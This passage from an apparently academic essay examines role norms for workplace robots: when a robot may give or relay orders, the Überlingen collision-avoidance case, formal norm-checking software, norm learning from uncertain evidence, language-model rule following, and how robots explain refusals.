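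| Relayed order | Yes,* if the sender may give orders to the supervisor. | Yes,* if the sender may give orders to the teammate. | Yes,* if the sender may give orders to the subordinate. |

Teammates can sound as if they are giving each other orders when they aren't. Suppose Sam and a robot have agreed that the robot will hold a panel while Sam tightens the bolts. When the panel is in place and the robot says "tighten them now", it is reminding Sam of their plan. If it told Sam to sweep the floor instead, it would be giving an order. Similarly, a robot that shows its supervisor, Riley, how to use a new sorting machine may say "press the green button first" without giving Riley an order.

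The "yes" for orders to a subordinate is the most doubtful cell, because it depends on the firm having delegated its authority properly and answering for the result. Requests also need care when the robot is in charge. If the system that assigns shifts asks who would like to stay late, a picker may reasonably suspect that it records refusals. Staff could treat the question as a request only if the firm made sure that refusals weren't recorded and told them so.

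Even when a robot is allowed to say something, it can say it tactlessly. Politeness research calls a remark "face-threatening" when it intrudes on someone's autonomy or self-image. Drawing on this research, Williams and colleagues suggest that moral correction from a robot might be especially face-threatening. A robot may remind a supervisor about an overdue safety check, for example, but it would do better not to do so in front of the whole warehouse.

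Robots will also be wrong about roles. People change jobs during the day, and Williams and colleagues stress that a robot can never be sure its picture of the situation is accurate. But the robot's rank only affects whether it may give orders, so a robot that can't tell whether the man by the loading bay is on its crew or is a visiting driver can still ask him to move or warn him about the lorry.

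### Passing on someone else's order

Read strictly, Wen and colleagues' rule is too broad, because it would stop the robot from telling Riley that the managing director wants a report by noon. Suppose Dana manages Riley and says to the robot, "Tell Riley to take out the trash." Dana could have told Riley in person, and Riley would have had the same duty. The robot may therefore pass the order on, but it should say that the order comes from Dana. Otherwise Riley will hear an order from a subordinate and won't know whom to ask about it.

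Suppose Jo, an intern who reports to Riley, tells a robot to have Riley take out the trash. Jo can't give Riley that order, either directly or through the robot. But it seems too strict for the robot to refuse outright, because interns may ask their supervisors for help. The robot could say, "Jo can't leave the front desk and wonders if you could take out the trash." The robot would be wrong to leave out Jo's name and tell Riley to do it.

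When a robot passes on an instruction, it has to check how the sender is related to the recipient, because checking only its own relationships would mislead it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a café customer is the robot's supervisor, and the robot may also manage the kitchen's order queue. That doesn't mean the customer can tell the cook to stop all other work and make a sandwich. The robot could tell the cook that the customer has a train to catch and leave the decision to whoever runs the kitchen.

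A robot can change the meaning of a manager's message even when it is only relaying it. If Dana, a manager, says "see if Riley has time to do the trash" and the robot tells Riley that Dana wants it done, the robot has turned a request into an order. It could also distort the message by leaving out a condition, such as that Riley should finish the payroll first. Repeating Dana's own words would avoid most of these mistakes, and Riley should be able to send a reply. The robot also has to know that the speaker is Dana. A mistake about this hardly matters when the task is taking out the trash, but someone posing as Dana might ask the robot to have a guard unlock the loading bay.

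The robot need not relay every order, even when it comes from the right person. If Dana wants Riley to fetch something from an aisle closed for repairs, the robot should object to Dana, who can withdraw the order. Williams and colleagues call this objection remonstrance, and recent writers on Confucian ethics treat it as a duty.

Some valid orders should be delivered by a person. Dana may have the authority to cancel Riley's leave, but a robot that brings the news can't discuss how the cancellation will affect Riley's family. If Dana has that authority, Riley would still have a duty to comply, but could fairly complain about how Dana chose to give the order.

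### When a machine's warning overrides the person in charge

The table lets a subordinate robot warn its supervisor, but it doesn't cover what a worker should do if the robot shouts "stop" while the shift lead is waving her forward. Aviation has had to settle a similar conflict. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. International rules call it ACAS, and its usual form is TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, the system first announces "traffic". If the danger continues, it gives a spoken command, such as "climb, climb", which is called a resolution advisory.

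On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane bound for Brussels approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes the last minute. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As he finished speaking, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was saying "climb". The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who couldn't see the systems' commands, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided about 35 seconds after the commands began, killing all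 71 people on board.

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if the automatic system had not reacted. The system's two advisories would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the automatic system. A rule about which to follow would have helped the crews more than a better sense of which instruction was wiser.

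Parts of such a rule already existed. ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out in a letter to its member states that under training guidance from 1997, pilots were to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instructions. But other international documents were vaguer, and one let pilots use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, although it also forbade manoeuvres against an advisory. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller told them. ICAO amended its procedures to require this in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004).

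The British version of the current rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, tightly limits the machine's priority. Pilots must follow the advisory over a contrary instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They may depart from their flight path only as far as the advisory requires, must tell the controller as soon as they can, and must return promptly to the controller's instruction after the conflict. Meanwhile, the controller does not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. ICAO gives alerts about stalling, windshear and the ground precedence over the advisory. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* keeps the pilot in command responsible for avoiding a collision. The machine therefore has priority on only one question, for a very short time, and only because regulators granted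 it in advance.

A factory could adopt a similar rule. Suppose a robot at a blind corner detects a forklift that the shift lead can't see, and tells a picker to stop just as he waves her across. There is no time to discuss it, and the robot has better information about the immediate danger. FlightGlobal gives a similar reason for trusting the aircraft's system first: the controller's radar is less accurate and updates more slowly. The picker should stop, provided the firm has told everyone beforehand that a robot's "stop" takes priority over the shift lead's signal. Once the forklift has passed, she should go back to following the shift lead, and the emergency doesn't entitle the robot to send her to a different aisle.

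Other features of the aircraft case apply less well to workplaces. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so somebody has to choose a direction for it. A warehouse control system can often stop the forklift, which is better than relying on a person to react. The aircraft systems also coordinate their commands, so one crew's disobedience can ruin the plan that the other crew is following. An evacuation through two narrow doors is similar, but telling one picker to stand still is not.

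Aviation rules also give pilots little freedom to act on what they see. ICAO warns that pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, particularly at night, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is concerned that crews may disregard advisories because of what they see. A picker in a well-lit aisle has more reason to trust what she sees. If a robot tells her to leave by a door and she can see smoke behind it, she should use another one, and the factory should include this in its rules.

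Airlines can train their pilots to respond to advisories, but a warehouse may have temporary staff on their first morning. People also need to know when the machine won't give instructions. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that in the 2025 collision, the airliner's system worked as designed, but altitude limits prevented it from issuing resolution advisories. A picker who relies on a robot's "stop" could similarly walk into danger in a part of the building that the robot's sensors don't cover.

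Überlingen also supports letting subordinates give warnings and advice. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official function on that flight, questioned the descent twice, but nobody pursued the question. Assistants in the Zurich control room told investigators that they avoided judging how controllers worked, because some controllers thought this exceeded an assistant's responsibilities. While the controller was struggling with a failed telephone line, one assistant knew there was a mobile phone in the room but didn't mention it. The assistants had no training in monitoring air traffic, so speaking up might not have revealed the conflict. But it would be a mistake to design a robot to hold back in the same way out of respect for its supervisor.

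### Whether people accept robots above them

Many people may not want a robot to be a supervisor at all. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 adults in the United States about seven relationships, including those between fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, and close friends. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and an AI. Both groups rated how far each party should follow four kinds of norm: care, hierarchy, transaction (keeping a fair exchange) and mating.

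In nearly all the relationships, participants wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even where the human had the traditionally lower position. For example, they thought a human student and an AI teacher should have equal authority. These findings are preliminary, and Reinecke and colleagues give no separate figures on hierarchy for supervisors and assistants.

The survey also asked participants to picture the world ten years ahead, with a superintelligent AI in the relationship. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, explain that research on these norms has to look forward because AI is developing so fast. They acknowledge that people might be wary of powerful AI, perhaps especially in a dominant role, because they fear it could replace or even exterminate humanity. Few warehouse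 pickers have these fears in mind when a robot gives them a task, so the survey may exaggerate how much they would mind. It could also understate their objections, since people might defer to a superintelligence on matters where they wouldn't trust an ordinary scheduling program.

If the pattern holds for ordinary robots, it could affect how people judge disobedience. Reinecke and colleagues summarise earlier research on human relationships, which found that Americans think refusing a reasonable order is worse where they expect more hierarchy, such as between a boss and an employee. People who don't expect hierarchy between themselves and a robot may therefore see little wrong in ignoring its orders, even when the firm supports them. Reinecke and colleagues propose testing such predictions on new groups of participants.

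People's preferences don't determine what a robot may do, because most people could be wrong about this, as they have been about other hierarchies. But a firm can easily respect those preferences. It could present a routing robot's instructions as the firm's own and let pickers challenge them, without giving the robot the title of shift lead.

### The objection that role ethics inherits patriarchy

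Classical Confucianism set out who should obey whom, and it often put women below men. Williams and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, noting that a robot might usefully recognise marriages among the people around it, but should treat them as "spouse–spouse" and rethink what each partner owes the other. Tom Williams, who helped to develop the Confucian approach to robots, and Yifei Zhu (2026) object much more strongly. They argue that the tradition's history is mired in strict patriarchy. To avoid its problems, they propose a feminist approach, which they present as a first step towards a feminist robot ethics.

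A rule such as "Don't give orders to your supervisor" could be sensible even if it has a bad history. The objection is more serious if the old pattern survives under new names. Three of the five replacement relationships are still unequal, and a robot that takes a role as given will also take its inequality as given. A community can practise and approve of a role that treats some of its members badly. The philosopher Christine Swanton argues that a role need not be a good one, and Zhu and colleagues concede the force of this point in their 2021 paper.

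Williams and colleagues discuss the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's Confucian laws for robots, the first of which requires a robot to fulfil its assigned role above all else. They doubt that such laws would work as programming but think they could guide designers. However, if a robot's assigned role is to keep junior staff in line, the first law gives a designer no reason to question that role.

The refusal in the office has a milder form of the problem, because the rule protects only people above the robot. Somebody still has to take out the trash, and the rule would let the robot pass the same request on to a junior colleague every day. If the women in this office usually clear away the cups, a robot that learned its roles by watching who does what would start sending them to do it, and it would be following local practice correctly.

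Confucian ethics offers some protection against this, because superiors also have duties and subordinates can object through remonstrance. Williams and colleagues also mention scholars who read Confucianism as a form of care ethics, a feminist approach that puts concern for others ahead of following norms. Beyond adopting this reading, a feminist revision would probably have to let people in lower positions help decide what the roles require. They might keep the rule about supervisors and add one about chores, so that when someone asks the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash, it first checks whose turn it is.

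## Writing role norms as rules a robot can check

Before a robot can check whose turn it is to take out the trash, someone has to store the rota, write a rule that refers to it, and supply a procedure for comparing the two. The same is true of ranks. Wen and colleagues did this for role norms, and describe their software as the first to put roles at the centre of a robot's moral reasoning. The method is short enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that the software can find reasons for a robot not to give an order, but can't establish that anyone would have to obey one.

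### The graph, the norms and the check

The software starts with a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point stands for someone the robot knows, and one stands for the robot itself. A line between two points means that the robot knows of a relationship between them, and its label lists the pairs of roles they hold. Riley can therefore be the robot's supervisor and its friend at the same time. Each pair of roles has this form:

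```
Rel(a, b, role of a, role of b)
```

For example, `Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student)` records that Nao, a small humanoid robot, teaches Jesse. Swapping the last two entries would make Jesse the teacher.

Circumstances take the form of short statements such as `taking_exam(Jesse)`. These statements and the relationships go into the knowledge base, while the norms go into a separate norm base. Each norm links some circumstances, C, and a relationship to a verdict on an action:

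```
C ∧ Rel(a, b, role of a, role of b) ⇒ D Act(x, action)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". D stands for one of the deontic operators O, P or F, and x, the party who acts, must be either a or b. Wen and colleagues give the example that a teacher should not give a student answers during an exam:

```
taking_exam(b) ∧ Rel(a, b, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F Act(a, give_answer(a, b))
```

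The letters are blanks for names. When Jesse asks Nao for the answer to question 7, a becomes Nao and b becomes Jesse.

Before the robot acts, it runs a procedure called `checkIfForbidden` on the proposed action. The procedure returns every norm whose operator is F and whose action matches the proposed one, provided the knowledge base contains both the norm's circumstances and its relationship once the names are filled in. Wen and colleagues wrote the procedure in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and used templates to turn the results into spoken refusals. Because the procedure returns all the matching norms, the robot can draw on all its reasons when it explains a refusal.

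### Running the check on Riley

In this notation, the rule about Riley becomes:

```
N1: in_workplace(a) ∧ Rel(a, b, Subordinate, Supervisor)
    ⇒ F Act(a, give_command(a, b))
```

Suppose the norm base also contains the exam norm, N2, and a norm N3 that permits subordinates to remind their supervisors of deadlines. The knowledge base contains two facts, `in_workplace(Robot)` and `Rel(Robot, Riley, Subordinate, Supervisor)`. Someone asks, "Can you tell Riley to take out the trash?" and the robot's language software turns this into the proposed action `Act(Robot, give_command(Robot, Riley))`. The check then runs as follows:

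1. **Operator.** N1 and N2 are prohibitions, so they stay. N3 is a permission, so it drops out.
2. **Action.** N1 is about giving a command, which matches if a is the robot and b is Riley. N2 is about giving an answer, so it drops out.
3. **Circumstances.** N1 now requires `in_workplace(Robot)`, which is in the knowledge base.
4. **Relationship.** N1 also requires `Rel(Robot, Riley, Subordinate, Supervisor)`, which is there too.

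The check returns N1, and the robot refuses because Riley is its supervisor.

This result depends heavily on how the language software translated the proposed action. If it had labelled the action `make_request`, N1 would not have matched and the robot would have gone ahead. The software therefore has to classify "tell" as an order or a request before it can apply the rules.

N1 also doesn't cover what Riley would have to do. If the bins are behind a fenced-off loading bay, sending anyone there may break a safety norm, but the check covers only the robot's act of speaking. Wen and colleagues recognise that a robot may need to refuse a command because of the steps needed to carry it out, and suggest combining their norms with planning software that checks those steps. In *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition*, Wen (2021) planned to add role norms to DIARC, a robot software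 architecture that Sarathy and colleagues also used for their knife example. DIARC had a similar weakness at the time, because it checked only whether an action was on a list of unacceptable ones and whether it would immediately bring about a forbidden state.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose Riley becomes the robot's teammate instead of its supervisor. Someone replaces the old relationship in the knowledge base with `Rel(Robot, Riley, Teammate, Teammate)`, N1 fails at the fourth step, and the check returns nothing. The robot correctly stops treating Riley as its supervisor. But teammates shouldn't give each other orders either, so the norm base needs another prohibition for them, which is easy to write in the same form. The more likely mistake is adding the new relationship without deleting the old one. The graph allows both, so the robot would keep deferring to Riley as a supervisor.

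Suppose Riley is still the supervisor, but the person asking is Dana, who manages Riley. Even with `Rel(Dana, Riley, Supervisor, Subordinate)` added to the knowledge base, the check still returns N1, because N1 has places for the robot and Riley but none for whoever made the request. The robot would refuse to deliver an order that Dana could have given Riley in person.

A designer could add a condition to N1 so that it doesn't apply when someone senior to Riley is asking. It seems better to treat relaying an order as a separate action with its own norm:

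```
N4: ¬Rel(c, b, Supervisor, Subordinate)
    ⇒ F Act(a, relay_command(a, c, b))
```

Here ¬ means "not", and c is the person who sent the message. N4 forbids the robot to relay an order unless the sender supervises the recipient. This goes beyond the published schema, where one of the two parties in the relationship performs the action. In N4 the relationship is between Dana and Riley, and the robot is a third party. N4 also requires the software to treat a missing fact as false, so if nobody has recorded Dana's promotion, the robot will refuse to relay her order.

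A different problem arises if there is a fire and someone asks the robot to tell Riley to leave by the north door. The check returns N1 again. N1 covers only commands, so it wouldn't apply if the robot's message counted as a warning, but "leave by the north door" is hard to describe as a mere warning. The designer could add "unless there is a fire" to N1, but would then need to add exceptions for gas leaks, runaway forklifts and any other emergency they could think of.

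An alternative, adding a norm that permits or obliges the robot to order people out during a fire, would have no effect in the published algorithm. The first step discards every norm that isn't a prohibition, so the software would never compare the new norm with N1. The robot needs a way to weigh norms against each other. Wen and colleagues mention that other researchers have often done this by giving norms precedence values, but their own procedure doesn't include any.

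Defeasible logic, a family of logics for rules that have exceptions, is a well-developed way to do this. *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, by Governatori and Rotolo, describes a version with ordinary facts, strict rules that allow no exceptions, defeasible rules that contrary evidence can defeat, and a list of which rules take priority over others. In the fire case, a designer could treat N1 as a defeasible rule against giving Riley orders and add another defeasible rule, N5, that a robot may order anyone out of a burning building.

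To conclude that the robot may order Riley out, the software needs a supporting rule whose conditions hold, which N5 provides. It must also confirm that no strict rule establishes the opposite and that, for each opposing rule, either its conditions don't hold or a stronger rule defeats it. The conditions of N1 do hold, so the software can reach this conclusion only if the designer has ranked N5 above N1. Without a ranking, the two rules block each other and the software reaches neither conclusion. The robot then follows its default, which may be to stay silent in a fire if the designer hasn't considered this case.

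### What an empty result means

When the check returns nothing, it has found no prohibition. The action may be fine, but it is also possible that nobody wrote the relevant norm, a fact is missing, or the language software gave the action an unexpected label.

Every norm in the schema requires a relationship, so no role norm can forbid the robot to give orders to a stranger, such as a visiting driver, with whom it has no recorded relationship. A robot that relied on this check alone could not order its supervisor to take out the trash but could order a visitor to do it. The simplest fix is to reverse the default and forbid the robot to give anyone an order unless the knowledge base lists that person as its subordinate for that kind of task.

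*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) explains that an action has weak permission if no norm forbids it, and strong permission only if a norm explicitly permits it. A robot whose check returns no norms therefore has weak permission at best. If the default were reversed, the robot would need strong permission for every order.

Even strong permission gives the picker no duty to do what the robot tells her, because that duty depends on a power the firm has delegated. The schema can partly represent this power. It lets either party to a relationship be the one who acts, so a designer could write a norm that obliges a subordinate to do whatever her supervisor has told her. But if someone entered a robot as her supervisor, the rule would make the robot itself the source of her duty, with no mention of the firm.

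Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed a better tool in 1996. Governatori and Rotolo describe it as a logical connective for saying that one act counts as another within an institution. For example, raising a hand counts as making a bid only under an auction's rules and only once the auction has begun. The connective can also link two institutional acts, as when one person's signing a contract in another's name counts as the other person signing it.

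That last case is very close to what happens when a warehouse robot directs a picker. A simplified version of the firm's rules might look like this:

```
tells(Robot, p, t) ∧ on_shift(p) ∧ picking_task(t)
    COUNTS AS  orders(Firm, p, t)

orders(Firm, p, t) ∧ employee(p)  ⇒  O Act(p, t)
```

The first rule makes the robot's message an order from the firm if person p is on shift and task t is a picking task. The second gives p a duty to carry out that order. If the robot tells a picker to wash the manager's car, the first rule doesn't apply, so she has no duty to wash it, even if no norm forbids the robot from telling her to. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* makes the actor's role part of the condition, so an act can count as institutional only when someone in the right role performs it.

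Programmers can already write rules of this kind. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) discusses eFLINT, a language designed to represent powers as well as permissions, prohibitions and obligations. In eFLINT, each duty has a holder and a claimant, the party entitled to see it fulfilled. Someone writing the warehouse rules would therefore have to name a claimant for the picker's duty, and the robot would be an odd choice.

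Keeping powers separate from permissions also makes it easy for a firm to write down what happens when a robot breaks its rules. Suppose the firm has forbidden the robot to reassign pickers in the last ten minutes of a shift, but a fault makes it do so anyway. The picker can't see the norm base. The firm might decide that the order still binds her and pay her for the extra time, or it might decide that the order never counted as one.

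Writing these norms as rules doesn't prove that the firm has any authority to delegate. A firm could write a rule that the robot's instruction counts as an order to work through the night, and the software would accept it. Governatori and Rotolo also limit their analysis to one agent acting within one institution, so it would need to be extended for a warehouse with forty pickers and several managers.

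### Tests for accepting an instruction

A robot in the office also has to decide whether it should act on the speaker's request. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five kinds of condition for accepting an instruction to do X:

- **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do X?
- **Capacity.** Is it physically able to do X?
- **Priority and timing.** Can it do X right now?
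- **Social role and obligation.** Does its role oblige it to do X?
- **Permissibility.** Would doing X violate a norm?

The last two combine in one rule, under which a robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue the goal and not permitted to leave it undone. In the example, the robot is obliged to pursue X when its superior wants X, except that certain goals are reserved for an administrator. A robot is permitted to leave a goal undone if pursuing it might harm someone, including the robot.

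Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rule with a Nao robot near the edge of a surface. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. When told to walk forward, it first accepted the goal, but then its sonar detected no support ahead, and it told the person so. When the person repeated the command, the robot had already stored the belief that there was no support ahead, so it refused without trying. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked forward.

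Briggs and Scheutz's approach has the better default for a robot that gives orders, because it requires a positive reason to act, which the speaker's role supplies. The check by Wen and colleagues allows any action unless it finds a prohibition. The two tests also examine different relationships, since Briggs and Scheutz's rules concern the speaker and the robot, while N1 concerns the robot and Riley. If the robot's own superior asked it to give Riley the trash, Briggs and Scheutz's example rules would oblige it to do so, because nothing about the request is unsafe, but N1 would prohibit it. A robot in an office needs both tests, along with a norm like N4 about the speaker and Riley.

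The person's promise to catch the robot was enough to remove its safety objection, which is a useful warning for designers. The workplace equivalent would be "Dana said it's fine", which anyone can say. An article in The Conversation on the same research raises the problem of deception. A child might pretend to play catch, then duck so that the robot's throw goes out of the window. It may be reasonable for a robot to accept a spoken assurance about danger when the speaker is standing there with arms out, but it needs to check a claim about someone else's authority against the firm's records.

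The five questions could also help a robot that assigns work to people. Before sending a picker to unload a truck, the robot could check whether she knows how to do it, whether she is fit to lift that day, whether she is in the middle of another task, whether the job belongs to her role, and whether any norm forbids it. It will often have to ask her, because she knows more about the condition of her back than the firm's database records.

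### Learning norms from uncertain evidence

Workplaces have too many unwritten norms for a designer to list them all. Wen's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Context-sensitive representations, reasoning, and communication for morally and socially competent robots*, includes work on learning norms from people and on choosing how specific each norm should be based on the strength of the evidence.

The learning method comes from an earlier paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of incomplete evidence, to give each norm two numbers between 0 and 1. The lower number is the support for the norm, and the upper number is 1 minus the support against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. A norm with no evidence either way has the interval [0, 1], while one with strong and consistent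 evidence has a narrow interval near 1 or 0.

In an example with invented numbers, the norm is "the robot may tell a picker which aisle to go to next". Five pickers say whether they agree. The robot gives each new answer a weight of 0.2 and what it has already learned a weight of 0.8. A "yes" moves both ends of the interval towards 1, and a "no" moves both towards 0.

| Answer | Lower end | Upper end |
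|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.36 | 1 |
| No | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Yes | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Yes | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The midpoint of the final interval is about 0.71. If the designer has told the robot to adopt norms whose midpoint is above 0.7, it adopts this one. But if the picker who said "no" had answered last, the interval would have been about [0.47, 0.80], with a midpoint of 0.64, and the robot would have rejected the norm. The same five opinions lead to different results because fixed weights favour recent answers. That makes sense if customs are changing, but otherwise the order of the answers is an arbitrary reason to adopt or reject a norm.

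Mistakes about context can do more damage. Sarathy and colleagues used 360 people's answers about what is allowed in various places, and 42% of the answers about talking in a library were favourable. They simulated two software agents that moved from a library into a boardroom, where everyone thought talking was allowed. The agent that always had the correct location produced an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library. The other was uncertain of its location near the boardroom door and counted some observations towards both places. Its interval was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes the true figure of 0.42. A robot that failed to detect the end of a training session might similarly learn from trainees who welcomed its orders that it can give orders on the warehouse floor.

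Narrower contexts also leave less evidence for each norm. *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) applied the method to what people mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?" The researchers asked 37 people on a college campus to interpret such sentences in a restaurant or a friend's house, with the listener either working as a waiter or not. Norms that ignored context had 74 data points each, but norms that specified both the place and the listener's job had about 18. The researchers had 115 norms when they kept every one with a midpoint above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.81 left six, none of which specified both place and job.

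These norms are for understanding polite requests, and they don't determine who may direct whom. They could help with the translation step in the Riley case, where the robot has to work out whether "Riley could help with the trash" is an order, a suggestion or a remark. But norms learned this way can't show which orders bind people, even if every picker gives the same answer.

Facts can be uncertain too. In the kitchen example by Sarathy and colleagues, the robot gave a rule about sharp objects a strength of 0.8, was 0.95 sure that it saw a sharp edge, and was certain that it was in a kitchen. Multiplying these gave support of 0.76 for the conclusion that the object would cut. The same arithmetic would work for a robot that is 95% sure the person by the printer is Riley. The role-norm software's knowledge base has no such numbers, because a fact is either in it or not.

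### Using a language model to judge

Many robots now run on large language models, which can apply a rule written in plain English to situations that no programmer listed. A model would probably recognise that "could somebody get Riley onto the bins" gives Riley a job, and that the usual rules might not hold in a fire. But it is hard to know whether the model will apply a particular firm's rules consistently.

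*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests whether models follow the rules they are given. It reversed the rules and the scoring in 11 episodes that depend on house rules, then ran seven models on them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A model that behaved well only because the original rules matched its habits would fail the reversed episodes. *LUDIUS* reports cases in which models did adjust to the rules supplied. An employer could run the same test with role norms, for example by telling the robot that in this office anyone may assign chores to anyone, Riley included, and checking whether it still refuses.

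Long and complicated rules are harder for models to apply. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 6,232 tasks that involve working out what rules oblige, permit or forbid, in areas such as American immigration administration. On the hard subsets, the best scores were 44.4% on numerical questions about statutes and, on housing questions, 46.6 out of 100 on a measure that balances the different kinds of answer. The results date from April, and newer models may do better. Most workplace role norms are also much simpler than a housing statute, although a large employer's rules on shifts, overtime and agency staff may not be.

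Simple rules can also cause trouble, at least for smaller models. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives nine open models the rule "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door" and asks which cards to turn over to see whether anyone has broken it. The right choices are the cards for a sunny day and for the guard leaving. In one example, three models chose the cards for a sunny day and for the guard unlocking the door. The unlocking card matches the wording of the rule but can't reveal a violation. This example was selected to illustrate mistakes, so it gives little indication of how often they occur. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that negation was particularly difficult and that the subject matter of an argument affected how models judged its logic, as it does with people. Both findings are worrying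 for role norms, which often contain "not" and "unless" and sometimes reflect odd local arrangements.

The rule-based check is more reliable than a language model in a narrow sense. Given the same action, norms and facts, it returns the same answer every time, and the norm it returns is the one that caused the refusal. An auditor can read the norm base, find N1 and delete it. The check usually fails because something is missing, and it gives no sign of this. A language model copes better with gaps, but it may answer differently when someone rephrases the question. It can also produce a convincing reason for a refusal, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what led to the decision.

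A language model and a rule checker can work together. *DeonticBench* includes an option in which the model translates the rules and facts into Prolog, and a separate program works out the answer, leaving a trace that people can inspect. In the office, a model would turn the spoken instruction into `relay_command(Robot, Dana, Riley)`, and the checker would apply the rules to it. This seems the best arrangement for orders at work, because a supervisor investigating a complaint could see whether the translation or the rule was at fault. The model can still make errors, however. If it mislabelled Dana's order as a request, the checker would give an answer that was logically consistent but wrong.

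Employers could test the translation and the judgement before using either. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which He and colleagues wrote household stories based on ten fixed norms, then compared three language models' judgements of violations with people's. A warehouse operator could write similar stories about its own roles and ask both pickers and managers to judge them, since the two groups may disagree about what counts as a violation.

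### Who chooses the norms

Wen and colleagues chose their role norms as examples and say there is no easy answer to where norms should come from. They worry that a robot's norms may be incomplete or inconsistent, and worry more that the norms may represent only the values and goals of people in power. They call for ways to find out which norms marginalised people value and to build those into such systems.

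Bias of this kind can enter without anyone writing an unfair rule. In defeasible logic, a manager could accept a norm that protects pickers' breaks and then rank "urgent orders come first" above it. The break norm would still be visible in the rule base, but urgent orders would override it whenever the two conflicted. In the learning method, each source of evidence is weighted by its reliability. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle weighted all their participants equally, but a firm using their format could give a manager's answer five times the weight of a picker's. The threshold for adopting a norm can also introduce bias. If nine pickers in ten are happy for the robot to call out orders across the floor, a robot that follows the majority will do so, even if the tenth is hard of hearing and keeps missing them.

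The firm may not have chosen the norms either. A robot that comes with a ready-made norm base follows its maker's ideas of what a supervisor is owed. If the robot runs on a language model, those ideas are harder to find because they come from training and nobody has listed them. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) is about robots of this kind that have to divide scarce attention among several people. If Dana and a new packer speak to a robot at the same time and it always turns to Dana, it is following a role norm that may not be written down anywhere.

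Explicit norms at least make it possible to count. Someone could go through the norm base and record which role each prohibition protects. If there are twenty that protect supervisors and two that protect packers, the staff have a specific complaint to make. They could also propose norms of their own. The rule about whose turn it is to do the chores would fit the schema fairly easily:

```
N6: ¬turn(b, trash) ∧ Rel(a, b, Colleague, Colleague)
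    ⇒ F Act(a, assign_chore(a, b, trash))
```

If everyone in the office is listed as a colleague, N6 protects the junior who took out the trash yesterday as well as it protects Riley. But N6 relies on the rota being right, and if only Riley can edit it, Riley could change it so that the junior has to take out the trash again.

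## Explaining the rules and the robot's refusals to staff

If Riley did edit the rota, the junior would notice only that the robot had sent her to the bins again. She could complain that this was unfair, but she couldn't point to the mistake unless she knew the robot followed the rota. Similarly, someone who asks the robot to give Riley a job, and hears only that it can't, won't know whether the robot is broken, Riley is busy or the office has a rule against it.

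### Four ways to refuse

Each norm in the software that Wen and colleagues wrote contains a circumstance and a relationship, so the robot can mention either, both or neither when it refuses. In Riley's case this gives four replies, slightly reworded here:

| Type of explanation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Action only | I can't assign tasks to Riley. |
| Contextual | I can't assign tasks to Riley, because I'm in the workplace and shouldn't give Riley commands here. |
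| Role | I can't assign tasks to Riley, because Riley is my supervisor and good subordinates don't command their supervisors. |
| Contextual role | I can't assign tasks to Riley, because we're in the workplace, Riley is my supervisor, and good subordinates don't command their supervisors at work. |

Wen and colleagues filmed the four types of reply in each of four scenes. Besides the office, there was an exam room where a robot teacher wouldn't give a student an answer, a machine shop where a robot wouldn't take its teammate Sam's toolbox, and a conference room where a robot wouldn't hide a meeting from its friend Alex. They recruited 121 people online and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each person watched four videos, each with a different scene and type of reply. After each video, participants rated the robot's intelligence, how well they understood its decisions, and four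 kinds of trust: in its reliability, capability, ethics and sincerity.

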